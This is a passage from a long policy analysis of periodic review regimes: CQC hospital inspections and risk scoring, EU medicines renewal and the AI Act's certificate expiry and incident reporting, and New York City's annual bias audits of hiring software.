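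Suppose 100 indicators applied to a trust, and it scored 1 on six of them, 2 on two and 0 on the rest. Its total would be 10 out of a possible 200, so R would be 5 percent. That would put the trust in the third-riskiest of CQC's six bands.

The researchers studied all 103 trust inspections that CQC completed and published between October 2013 and September 2015, which covered 90 trusts, or 55 percent of those in England. They paired each inspection grade with the trust's latest risk score before the visit, which was 77 days old on average. They counted the top three risk bands as high risk, as CQC did.

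| Risk before inspection | Good or Outstanding | Requires Improvement or Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High (50 inspections) | 11 | 39 |
| Low (53 inspections) | 10 | 43 |

The tool was right in 49 of 103 cases, or 47.6 percent. Even a perfect ranking would have been right in only 71, because four-fifths of the trusts did badly and the tool marked only about half as high risk, so the raw percentage isn't a fair summary. Comparing the risk bands is more informative. Inspectors gave a poor grade to 78 percent of the high-risk trusts and 81 percent of the low-risk ones, so the band was no help in deciding where to inspect. The exact score did no better. Each extra point was associated with about 7 percent higher odds of a poor grade, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 9 percent lower to 26 percent higher.

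The tool did slightly better at finding the worst trusts. In the riskiest band, 6 of 27 trusts were rated Inadequate, compared with 7 of 76 in the other bands. This was the most favourable of several cut-offs the researchers tried, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the tool still missed more than half of the Inadequate trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues couldn't establish why the tool failed, but offered four possible explanations. The formula gave every indicator the same weight, so flu vaccinations counted as much as deaths. Most of the data described whole trusts and could hide one bad ward. The inspectors' grades might be unreliable, or the data and the grades might measure different things.

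*Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) tested the first explanation by deriving the indicators' weights from the data. It had usable figures on 57 indicators for 120 trusts. A model built on the trusts in CQC's earlier inspections reproduced all of their overall grades, but it got 24 percent right for the trusts inspected later, about the same as chance.

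This is weaker evidence against the indicators than it looks, because a model with 57 indicators and only about 60 trusts to learn from can match every grade by fitting chance patterns in the data. It will then fail on new trusts even if a few indicators are useful. The researchers recognised this overfitting, and they found no useful model with machine learning either. A new body reviewing a few dozen AI deployments would have the same shortage of cases.

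Other studies had more success with narrower measures. *Wisdom of patients* (2017) combined patients' feedback into a single score and concluded that the score could identify a high-risk group of organisations for inspection almost in real time. Among family doctors, *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* found a modest link between earlier prescribing and later inspection grades, although similar studies of maternity and emergency departments had found none.

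Routine records have also helped expose a scandal. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run a system that checks hospital records every month for unusually high death rates across 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the system's alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. Checking whether too many patients with a particular condition are dying is much easier than predicting the overall grade a team of inspectors will give.

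CQC later replaced Intelligent Monitoring. *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an account by UKRI, the public body that funds British research, attributes the change to the study. To design the replacement, CQC looked for the indicators most closely related to its own ratings. That should help the new system predict ratings, but the system may also miss any problems that inspectors miss.

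### Whether inspections make hospitals safer

Castro-Avila and colleagues asked whether patients came to less harm after an inspection. They measured harmful falls and pressure ulcers that develop at least 72 hours after admission, both of which reflect the quality of nursing. Trained staff at each trust count both on one day a month. The study covered April 2012 to June 2016. It compared 66 trusts that CQC inspected under its new system in the year from September 2013 with 46 that it inspected under the old system in that year and 38 that it did not inspect.

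The researchers estimated how fast each rate was changing before and after the inspection. For the uninspected trusts, they compared the periods before and after November 2013. The table gives the estimated monthly fall in each rate, in cases per 10,000 patients.

| Trusts | Falls, before | Falls, after | Ulcers, before | Ulcers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inspection | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
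| Old inspection | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| No inspection | 2.5 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 |

Improvement slowed in all three groups, including the uninspected trusts, so the disruption of an inspection probably does not explain the slowdown. Pressure ulcer rates may have kept improving slightly faster in the uninspected trusts, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The researchers concluded that neither type of inspection had a positive effect large enough to matter clinically.

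The comparison does not show that inspections are useless. The trusts counted their own falls and ulcers, so if an inspection leads nurses to report more of them, the hospital will look more dangerous. CQC also sent its new teams disproportionately to troubled trusts, 27 percent of which were in special measures. The uninspected trusts knew that inspectors were coming, and half of them had an inspection within about five months of the study year. The comparison can therefore detect an effect of being inspected in a particular year, but not the effect of having an inspectorate.

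One finding suggests that trusts respond to the prospect of a visit. When CQC announced an inspection under the old system, pressure ulcers fell immediately by about 47 per 10,000 patients. Trusts awaiting the new inspection showed no such drop. Staff may have taken better care of patients or left more ulcers unrecorded, but the figures don't show which.

*Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspections reduce adverse events on acute hospitals* analyses the same measures and reaches a more favourable conclusion, but only for trusts with poor performance. It defines improvers as trusts whose rates were already falling before the inspection. A third of the 143 trusts had flat or rising rates. A larger benefit in weaker trusts is plausible, because they have more to fix. But trusts chosen when their performance is unusually poor tend to improve anyway, so this result needs a comparison with similar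 trusts that were not inspected.

In the study of family doctors, prescribing changed slightly after an inspection, in ways that depended on the grade the practice had received. These changes cancelled out across all practices, so an average effect near zero can hide real changes in both directions.

### Ratings that went out of date

CQC carried out around 15,800 inspections in 2019–20 and 6,700 in 2023–24, according to Dash. It had suspended routine inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the number had still not recovered four years later.

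By July 2024 the average rating was 3.9 years old, and the oldest for a general hospital dated from June 2014. CQC estimated that it had never rated 19 percent of the places it had the power to inspect. In 2015, CQC took 142 days to reinspect a provider rated as requiring improvement. By 2024 it took 360 days, so a care home could fix everything the inspectors had criticised and still lose contracts for a year because of its old rating.

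Even a recent rating could rest on old evidence, because CQC combined the results of inspections from different years. If inspectors visited a hospital's surgical wards in 2016, its maternity unit in 2019 and its emergency department in 2024, the overall rating would look new but would mostly describe the hospital as it was several years earlier. Dash wrote that combining results this way "cannot be credible or right". The practice would be worse for AI systems, since a supplier can replace a model overnight.

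The causes were mainly internal. In 2023, CQC merged its specialist directorates for hospitals, family doctors and social care into mixed local teams while also introducing new software and a new assessment framework. Inspectors sometimes had to cover sectors they didn't know. Uploading evidence took so long that one inspector told Dash it was now impossible to inspect as often as before. National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined* reported that, according to the interim findings, some inspectors had never been in a hospital. Staff and unions had warned managers about the changes, without effect. The health secretary, Streeting (2024), told Parliament that the interim findings were shocking and that he had concluded CQC was not fit for purpose.

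CQC accepted the main recommendations and has undone much of the reorganisation. It again has separate inspectorates for different sectors, under four chief inspectors. CQC's *Our January update* (2026) reported over 5,000 assessments since April 2025, and 50 percent more inspections in November 2025 than a year earlier. The pace has clearly picked up but is still well below that of 2019–20.

The new assessment method has taken longer. CQC plans separate frameworks for hospitals, mental health, primary care and social care, each describing what care looks like at every grade. Inspectors tested drafts in the summer of 2026. The software company Credentially had expected final versions by the end of that summer (*The CQC assessment framework 2026*, 2026). But CQC decided that the drafts needed more work and planned further talks with each sector in the autumn, according to Log my Care, another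 software supplier. The evaluation of the trials was due in November.

Published rules for reviewers are therefore not enough to keep ratings current. CQC had a legal mandate, a large staff and a risk-based policy for deciding whom to inspect, but nothing happened automatically when an inspection was late. If its ratings had lapsed after a fixed period, the backlog would have become obvious much sooner, but thousands of hospitals, surgeries and care homes would have lost their ratings through no fault of their own.

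### One word or a profile

The dispute over simple grades has been fiercer in English schools. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, used to give every state school a single headline judgement, from Outstanding to Inadequate. Opposition grew after the suicide of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. A coroner found that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to her death. The government abolished the headline judgement for state schools in September 2024. Ofsted continued to grade separate areas of a school's work, and since November 2025 it has presented the grades in a report card.

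The main argument for a single grade is that people use it. Dash cites a CQC survey in which 76 percent of respondents had considered the inspection report and rating when choosing a care home, and one in ten had changed their choice after checking. A patient choosing between two hospitals is unlikely to compare 34 statements about each. Simple grades also put pressure on managers. Castro-Avila and colleagues cite research by Bevan and Fasolo suggesting that reputation improves public services when results are ranked, easy for the public to understand and followed up. They thought that CQC's reports were public but hard to understand.

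The argument for a profile is that a single grade can hide the most important fact. In the inspections that Griffiths and colleagues studied, more than half of the trusts with a good overall grade required improvement on at least one of the five questions. Someone about to give birth needs to know if the maternity unit is dangerous, even if the eye clinic is excellent.

Sorting hospitals into grades also exaggerates some differences and hides others. Allen and colleagues give the example of a trust that falls just short of the risk threshold on every indicator and so appears to have no risks. Another trust does far better on every indicator but one, where it barely crosses the threshold, and the tool marks it as riskier. The letter grades that outside groups now give AI companies can distort comparisons in the same way.

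CQC will keep the four grades for each of the five questions but abolish the numerical scores beneath them, so inspectors will choose each grade directly after considering all the evidence on that question (*Our initial response to our public consultation*, 2026). About 80 percent of respondents supported the proposed changes to how CQC inspects and rates providers. There was no agreement on whether to bring back an overall grade for trusts, so CQC will continue to grade only their leadership.

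Dropping the scores removes some false precision but, as the law firm Mills & Reeve points out, puts more weight on inspectors' judgement. An outsider could check whether a set of scores added up, whereas a hospital that disputes a holistic judgement has to argue about the evidence and the published description of each grade. Independent reviews had raised concerns about the existing method, and in response CQC planned its trials to test whether providers could clearly understand how inspectors had reached their ratings, according to CQC's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method*.

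## Approvals that expire in European law: medicines and high-risk AI systems

CQC's ratings had no expiry date, so old grades stayed in force when inspections fell behind. European medicines law, by contrast, has long ended a company's permission to sell a new medicine after five years unless the company applies for renewal and regulators agree. The European Union has now decided to drop the five-year limit for most medicines, two years after it adopted expiring certificates for some high-risk AI systems in the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence.

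### One renewal, five years after approval

A *marketing authorisation* is the permission a company needs to sell a medicine. For most innovative medicines, a single authorisation covers the whole EU. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the medicine, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, grants the authorisation.

Under EMA's *Guideline on the processing of renewals in the centralised procedure* (2016), a company must apply to renew a medicine's five-year authorisation at least nine months before it runs out. If the company doesn't, the authorisation expires by law, even if nobody has found a problem. A successful renewal usually makes the authorisation permanent, so a typical medicine is renewed only once. Regulators can instead require one further five-year term for reasons connected with safety monitoring, for example because too few patients have taken the medicine.

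Renewal depends on whether the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. The company compiles a file of evidence covering suspected side effects, clinical trials and other studies, how well any measures to reduce known risks have worked, and new treatments that might change the comparison. It must include negative results and data on unapproved uses. It must also list the changes it has made since approval and the conditions it has met.

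If the company has kept the regulators informed, they will already know much of the safety data in the renewal file. Throughout the five years, they receive reports of *suspected adverse reactions*, individual cases in which a medicine may have harmed a patient. The company also submits *periodic safety update reports*, which summarise the evidence on the medicine's safety. For the renewal file, the company has to bring all this together, add anything that has emerged since the last periodic report, and point out any new risk that the regulators haven't yet assessed. EMA doesn't normally re-examine the whole original application.

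The company's medical expert must sign a statement that the medicine can safely stay on the market indefinitely. This statement is hardly independent evidence, since the company has the most to lose from a refusal. EMA's assessors check the file and can ask for more information. Incorrect or outdated information can be a reason to refuse renewal. The assessors also consider inspections of the manufacturers and of the company's system for tracking side effects.

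The company applies for renewal nine months before the authorisation is due to expire, and it may stop adding data to the file 90 days before it applies, so the data can be about a year old by the expiry date.

### From the committees to the Commission

Two EMA committees assess most renewals. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee specialises in side effects, and the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) weighs risks against benefits and adopts the opinion. A lead assessor from each committee contributes to a joint report by day 60. The CHMP can adopt its opinion on day 90. If questions remain, it can adopt the opinion on day 120, and the day count normally pauses for 30 days while the company answers.

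The CHMP tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. If there is no majority, the opinion counts as negative, whereas in Colorado a judge passes on a tied vote. Members who disagree must give their reasons, which EMA attaches to the opinion.

A company can ask for a re-examination, which different lead assessors handle. The Commission makes the final decision. EMA publishes a summary of any negative opinion and updates its public assessment report on the medicine after the Commission has decided. If the Commission refuses renewal, EMA publishes the decision and the reasons, and the company can no longer put the medicine on the EU market.

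The grounds for refusal include evidence that the medicine is harmful or doesn't work, that its risks outweigh its benefits, or that the company hasn't met the conditions of its approval. A medicine counts as ineffective only when evidence establishes that it cannot produce therapeutic results. A medicine whose benefit is uncertain doesn't meet that test, although the CHMP could still conclude that its risks outweigh its benefits.

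### How often renewal ends an approval

It is hard to tell how often renewal has led to refusal, new conditions or a second five-year term. EMA reports each outcome in its assessment report on the medicine, so a reliable total would require reading the reports one by one. A count of refusals would also miss companies that never applied for renewal. Some may have expected a bad result, like judges who retire before a retention vote, while others may have stopped making money from the medicine. Under the reform, companies must tell EMA when they decide not to apply and explain why.

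There is more evidence on *conditional* authorisations, which the EU grants when a medicine meets an unmet need but the company hasn't yet collected comprehensive data. These last one year at a time. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that they should be reversible if a medicine disappoints, but that they are barely reversible in practice. One of its examples is ataluren, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Later trials did not show that ataluren worked, yet it stayed on sale at more than €200,000 a year.

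The CHMP recommended against renewing ataluren's authorisation in September 2023 and repeated its advice after a re-examination. In 2024 the Commission sent the question back to the committee, which again advised against renewal. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, more than ten years after granting an approval that was nominally for one year. Regulators had to review the approval regularly under the annual deadline, but they still took a long time to settle the question.

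Deadlines don't seem to produce missing evidence either. The same paper cites research on 48 cancer medicines that EMA approved for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, the benefit was still uncertain for 33 of those uses. Of 44 uses that initially lacked evidence of longer survival, only three had gained it. At least half of the approvals were more than five years old by then, so many of these medicines must have reached their renewal date. To get the trials done, regulators would have to make them a condition of approval and be willing to refuse renewal when a company doesn't finish them.

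### Why the EU is dropping the deadline

The reform has passed, but its general rules don't apply yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma*. Parliament gave its final approval in November. The EU published the law on 3 December, to enter into force on 23 December, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Most of the reform applies only 24 months after that, in late December 2028, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026). Until then the old rules continue, so a medicine authorised in March 2023 still needs a renewal by March 2028.

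| Type of authorisation | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Five years, then usually permanent after one renewal. Regulators can require a second five-year term | Permanent from the start, unless the Commission sets a five-year term on safety grounds |
| Conditional | One year, renewable | One year, renewable, for the first three years, then every two years |
| Exceptional circumstances, where the company cannot provide comprehensive data | Five years, with a reassessment at least once a year | Reassessment within two years, then at intervals that depend on the risk |

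The EU had already made a similar change for animal medicines. According to *Renewals*, guidance from HMA, the network of national medicines regulators, veterinary authorisations granted after 28 January 2022 are permanent, except those for limited markets or exceptional circumstances.

EMA calls renewals an unnecessary administrative burden unless its committees require them on safety grounds. The European Parliament gave the same reason in *Deal on comprehensive reform of EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The argument is that regulators don't need a deadline because they can act at any time. They receive reports of side effects as they emerge, and EMA can demand data on a medicine's benefits and risks whenever it wants. If a medicine turns out to be dangerous in its eighth month, regulators should act then rather than wait until year five.

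For example, the EU conditionally approved the cancer medicine olaratumab in 2016 and withdrew the approval in 2019 because a larger trial found that it didn't help patients live longer. Renewals also take up time that assessors could spend on more urgent work, and the reform shortens the assessment of a new medicine from 210 days to 180.

The best argument for keeping the deadline is that monitoring detects harm much better than it detects a lack of benefit. A patient may well report a severe allergic reaction, but one whose cancer spreads despite an ineffective medicine usually has no reason to blame the medicine. At renewal, regulators have to consider both the medicine's benefits and its harms, and compare it with newer treatments.

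A deadline also changes what happens if nobody acts. Under the old rules, a medicine suspended at its renewal date loses its authorisation unless the company can justify lifting the suspension. With a permanent authorisation, the suspension could continue until somebody revokes the authorisation.

At present, regulators can review five years of data, conclude that too few patients have taken the medicine, and set another five-year term. The reform requires the Commission to decide on any time limit when it first approves the medicine, and one renewal makes the approval permanent. If the data turn out to be too limited, EMA can still demand further studies, but a second term is no longer possible.

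The reform seems reasonable for medicines that have been through full trials and whose makers keep sending regulators safety data. It keeps regular reviews for the medicines with the least evidence. It also keeps a time-limited authorisation valid until the Commission decides on renewal, provided the company applied on time, so patients don't lose access because of delays at the regulator. The risk is that a slow decision leaves a doubtful medicine on the market, as happened with ataluren.

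### Which AI systems need a certificate

No EU agency approves AI systems the way EMA and the Commission approve medicines. Instead, the AI Act makes the *provider* responsible for ensuring that a high-risk system passes a *conformity assessment* before it goes on sale or into use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For some systems, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work, carries out the assessment and issues a certificate.

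Article 44 limits these certificates to five years for AI in products that older EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and four years for the high-risk uses that the AI Act itself lists. The provider can ask for any number of extensions, each up to the same length, but the notified body must reassess the system before each one. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

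However, most of the listed uses don't need a certificate.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised technical standards; otherwise a notified body | Four years, if a notified body is involved |
| Other listed uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider | No certificate |
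| AI in products under older safety laws | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Five years |

The invented triage assistant would be on the list, because the Act covers systems that triage emergency patients. Being listed would by itself only require the supplier to assess its own product. A notified body would be involved if the assistant also counted as a medical device and medical device law required one.

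A provider's own assessment has no expiry date. The provider must repeat it after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider specified them in advance. This is a form of triggered review, but the provider is the first to judge whether a change requires a new assessment.

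There is no record of renewals yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A four-year certificate issued on the first date would expire in December 2031, and a five-year certificate issued on the second would expire in August 2033. Notified bodies can set shorter terms, so some renewals may come sooner.

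The certificates don't cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. The Act imposes separate duties on the providers of these models, and providers whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. None of these duties involves a certificate that expires. If a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, any certificate applies to the system, not the model.

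### What providers must monitor and report

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider has to follow a written plan and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system may supply some of the data. Authorities can ask for documentation, but the provider doesn't have to send them regular summaries like the periodic safety reports that pharmaceutical companies must submit.

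Under Article 73, the provider must report *serious incidents* to the national authority that supervises products on the market. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

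The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Medical devices already have their own reporting rules, so under Article 73 their providers need only report breaches of fundamental rights.

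The authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, and it can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market without waiting for its certificate to expire. But many problems may go unreported. The definition of a reportable incident leaves out near misses. Discrimination by hiring software could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to suspect it.

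The public will see less than the authorities. An EU database will list most of the high-risk uses that the Act names, along with each system's purpose, its status, and a copy of any certificate and its expiry date. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go in a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure will go in national registers. The database won't include incident reports, and the Act doesn't require notified bodies to publish their full assessments. Anyone will be able to look up when a certificate expires, but probably not what the notified body found when it extended the certificate. EMA's assessment reports reveal much more about a medicine.

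### What a deadline adds to incident reports

A deadline adds least when regulators already receive regular summaries of the evidence, have experts to read them, and can act immediately. European medicines regulation comes close to this, at least for safety. The AI Act gives authorities the power to act but not the regular summaries, so a deadline could be more useful there.

Suppose the triage assistant ranks one elderly patient too low each week at each of 100 hospitals. Nurses catch nearly all of these errors, so nobody files a serious incident report, and staff at any one hospital see too few cases to notice a pattern. Together, the hospitals have about 5,200 such errors a year, enough for a reviewer to work out which kinds of patients the system ranks too low. Article 72 requires the supplier to look for such patterns, but an independent reassessment would test whether it had done so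 properly.

When a notified body certifies a system under the AI Act's own procedure, the certificate has an expiry date. The body must also periodically audit how the provider manages quality, and it can run further tests on the system. Systems that providers assess themselves, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, have neither an expiry date nor regular outside checks, although compulsory reassessment would add the most for these systems.

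Extending expiry dates to all high-risk AI systems would create a lot of work for notified bodies, and CQC's backlog shows what can happen when reviewers have too much to do. One way to limit the work, suggested by the medicines reform, is to review products more often when there is less evidence about them. Article 44 allows this because its four- and five-year terms are maximums. A notified body could give an unfamiliar system an 18-month certificate and a well-tested one the full term.

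The case for making an approval permanent after one renewal is weaker for AI than for medicines. Regulators can learn a good deal about a tablet's sixth year of use from the first five, because the substance stays the same. If a provider has replaced the model inside a triage assistant, much of the earlier evidence concerns a different system.

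## Hiring software in New York City: a published audit every year

The EU's AI Act will let companies that sell hiring software assess their own products, but New York City already requires an outside audit. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), an employer may not use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

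### A one-year term with no standing reviewer

An audit is valid for one year. An employer that keeps using the tool after that without a new audit breaks the law, even if nobody has complained. The audit therefore works as a condition for renewal each year. The EU's conditional approvals for medicines also last one year.

The employer or the software's vendor, which has an interest in the result, chooses and pays the auditor. The law has no equivalent of Colorado's commissions or the European Medicines Agency. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

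The auditor has to report statistics about sex and race, but doesn't judge whether the tool is fit to stay in use. The employer alone decides that. According to the department's guide, the law doesn't require any particular action in response to the results, so an employer can publish an audit showing a large disparity and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but somebody has to enforce them separately.

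Auditors mainly use the operating record, which the rules call "historical data". They may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Nobody has to survey recruiters or applicants, or collect incident reports.

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

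### How to calculate the impact ratio

The main statistic in an audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women for interview. The selection rates are 30 percent and 22 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

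Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's example, this produces 23 ratios for one tool.

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a harmful disparity. The 0.73 in the example falls below that threshold, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify its selection criteria. Local Law 144 sets no passing score.

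The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group yet be useless. The law does not require auditors to look at age or disability.

Even for sex and race, the scoring rate can miss a disparity because few employers interview everyone above the median. In another invented example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 1.00. The employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women. At that cut-off, the ratio for women is 5 / 15 = 0.33.

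When a group is small, one person can change the result. The city's example of a scoring tool includes a group of four men, three of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored lower, the ratio would have been about 0.67. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but the smallest groups, often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, may get no figures.

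### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the tool's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Two employers can use the same software to help rank applicants, but only one of them may need an audit. If the first gives the software's score 50 percent of the weight, a recruiter's assessment 30 percent and experience 20 percent, it needs an audit because the score counts most. If the second gives the score and the recruiter's assessment 40 percent each, it doesn't need one, provided it never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. A person who applied to both companies would have the law's protection only at the first.

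Only the employer knows how much weight it gives the score, and it doesn't have to explain its reasoning or report that it has decided the law doesn't apply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion".

Wright and colleagues would instead define covered tools by their purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer claimed to give it. This definition would cover some tools with little influence on hiring, but outsiders could check employers' compliance much more easily.

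### The search for audits at 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues measured how many employers had published audits. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, plus major internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for each employer's audit and its notice to applicants, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, then found two more audits by writing to the employers.

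| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An outsider can't tell whether any of the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, or may have used tools that fell outside the law's definition. Others may have posted an audit on a page that the students didn't find, or sent their notices by email or post, which the law allows. But some may have broken the law because they didn't know about it, kept using a tool while looking for an auditor, or withheld a finished audit.

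Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the rule, because it doesn't know whether the rule applies to that employer. The public knows how many audits were published but not how many should have been. If 40 of the 391 employers were using covered tools, 18 audits would mean that 45 percent of them had published one. If 300 were, the figure would be 6 percent.

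Of the 26 employers that completed a survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and the researchers had no way to check.

Later searches found more audits, but not many. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage job applications, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

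### Which results employers publish

An employer that receives a bad audit has a reason to hide it, because publishing it could give evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer or to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. The city's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case. An employer may also reasonably doubt that the city will notice a violation.

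The early results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. By September 2024, two of the 25 companies on a crowd-sourced list had taken their reports down, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Before Wright and colleagues began their search, one employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

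In the later and larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because an audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one, especially for small groups. Still, the figure shows that employers publish some unfavourable results. But the published audits can't establish how biased hiring software is in general, because nobody knows what the unpublished ones contain.

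### Problems with the data

Auditors often didn't know the race or sex of the applicants. In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83 percent lacked this information for at least some people, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. The city doesn't let auditors infer the missing data, for example from names.

The researchers calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

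s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit for a group's selection rate assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the earlier example, the tool selected 66 of 300 women. With another 100 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be from 66 / 400 = 16.5 percent to 166 / 400 = 41.5 percent. Dividing by the men's 30 percent gives a ratio between 0.55 and 1.38, so the audit couldn't establish which sex the tool favoured.

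In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The second problem is that an audit may rely on other employers' data. Vendors often serve many employers, and the rules let auditors pool those employers' data. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data, but the rules set no minimum share. Pooling gives an auditor enough cases to study, particularly for small employers. However, employers set different cut-off scores and hire for different jobs, so a pooled audit may describe the product well but provide little information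 about how one employer uses it.

Test data, which 16 percent of the reports relied on, can be worse. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in other audits the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Such results may be unrelated to the tool's effect on real applicants.

The rules leave much of this to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on practitioners' experience, notes that the only analysis the law explicitly requires is of disparities between groups. The framework's own criteria also cover whether someone at the company is responsible for the risk of bias and whether the company has assessed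 that risk. They require reasons for basic choices, such as whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and reliability among the challenges their auditing firm met when it built software for these audits.

The annual deadline didn't guarantee new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have published a new audit after the search ended. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. The department doesn't restrict which period the data covers, although it tells auditors to explain any limits. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which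 erased the previous one. The researchers recommend that the enforcing agency keep every audit in a public archive.

### What the state's auditors found

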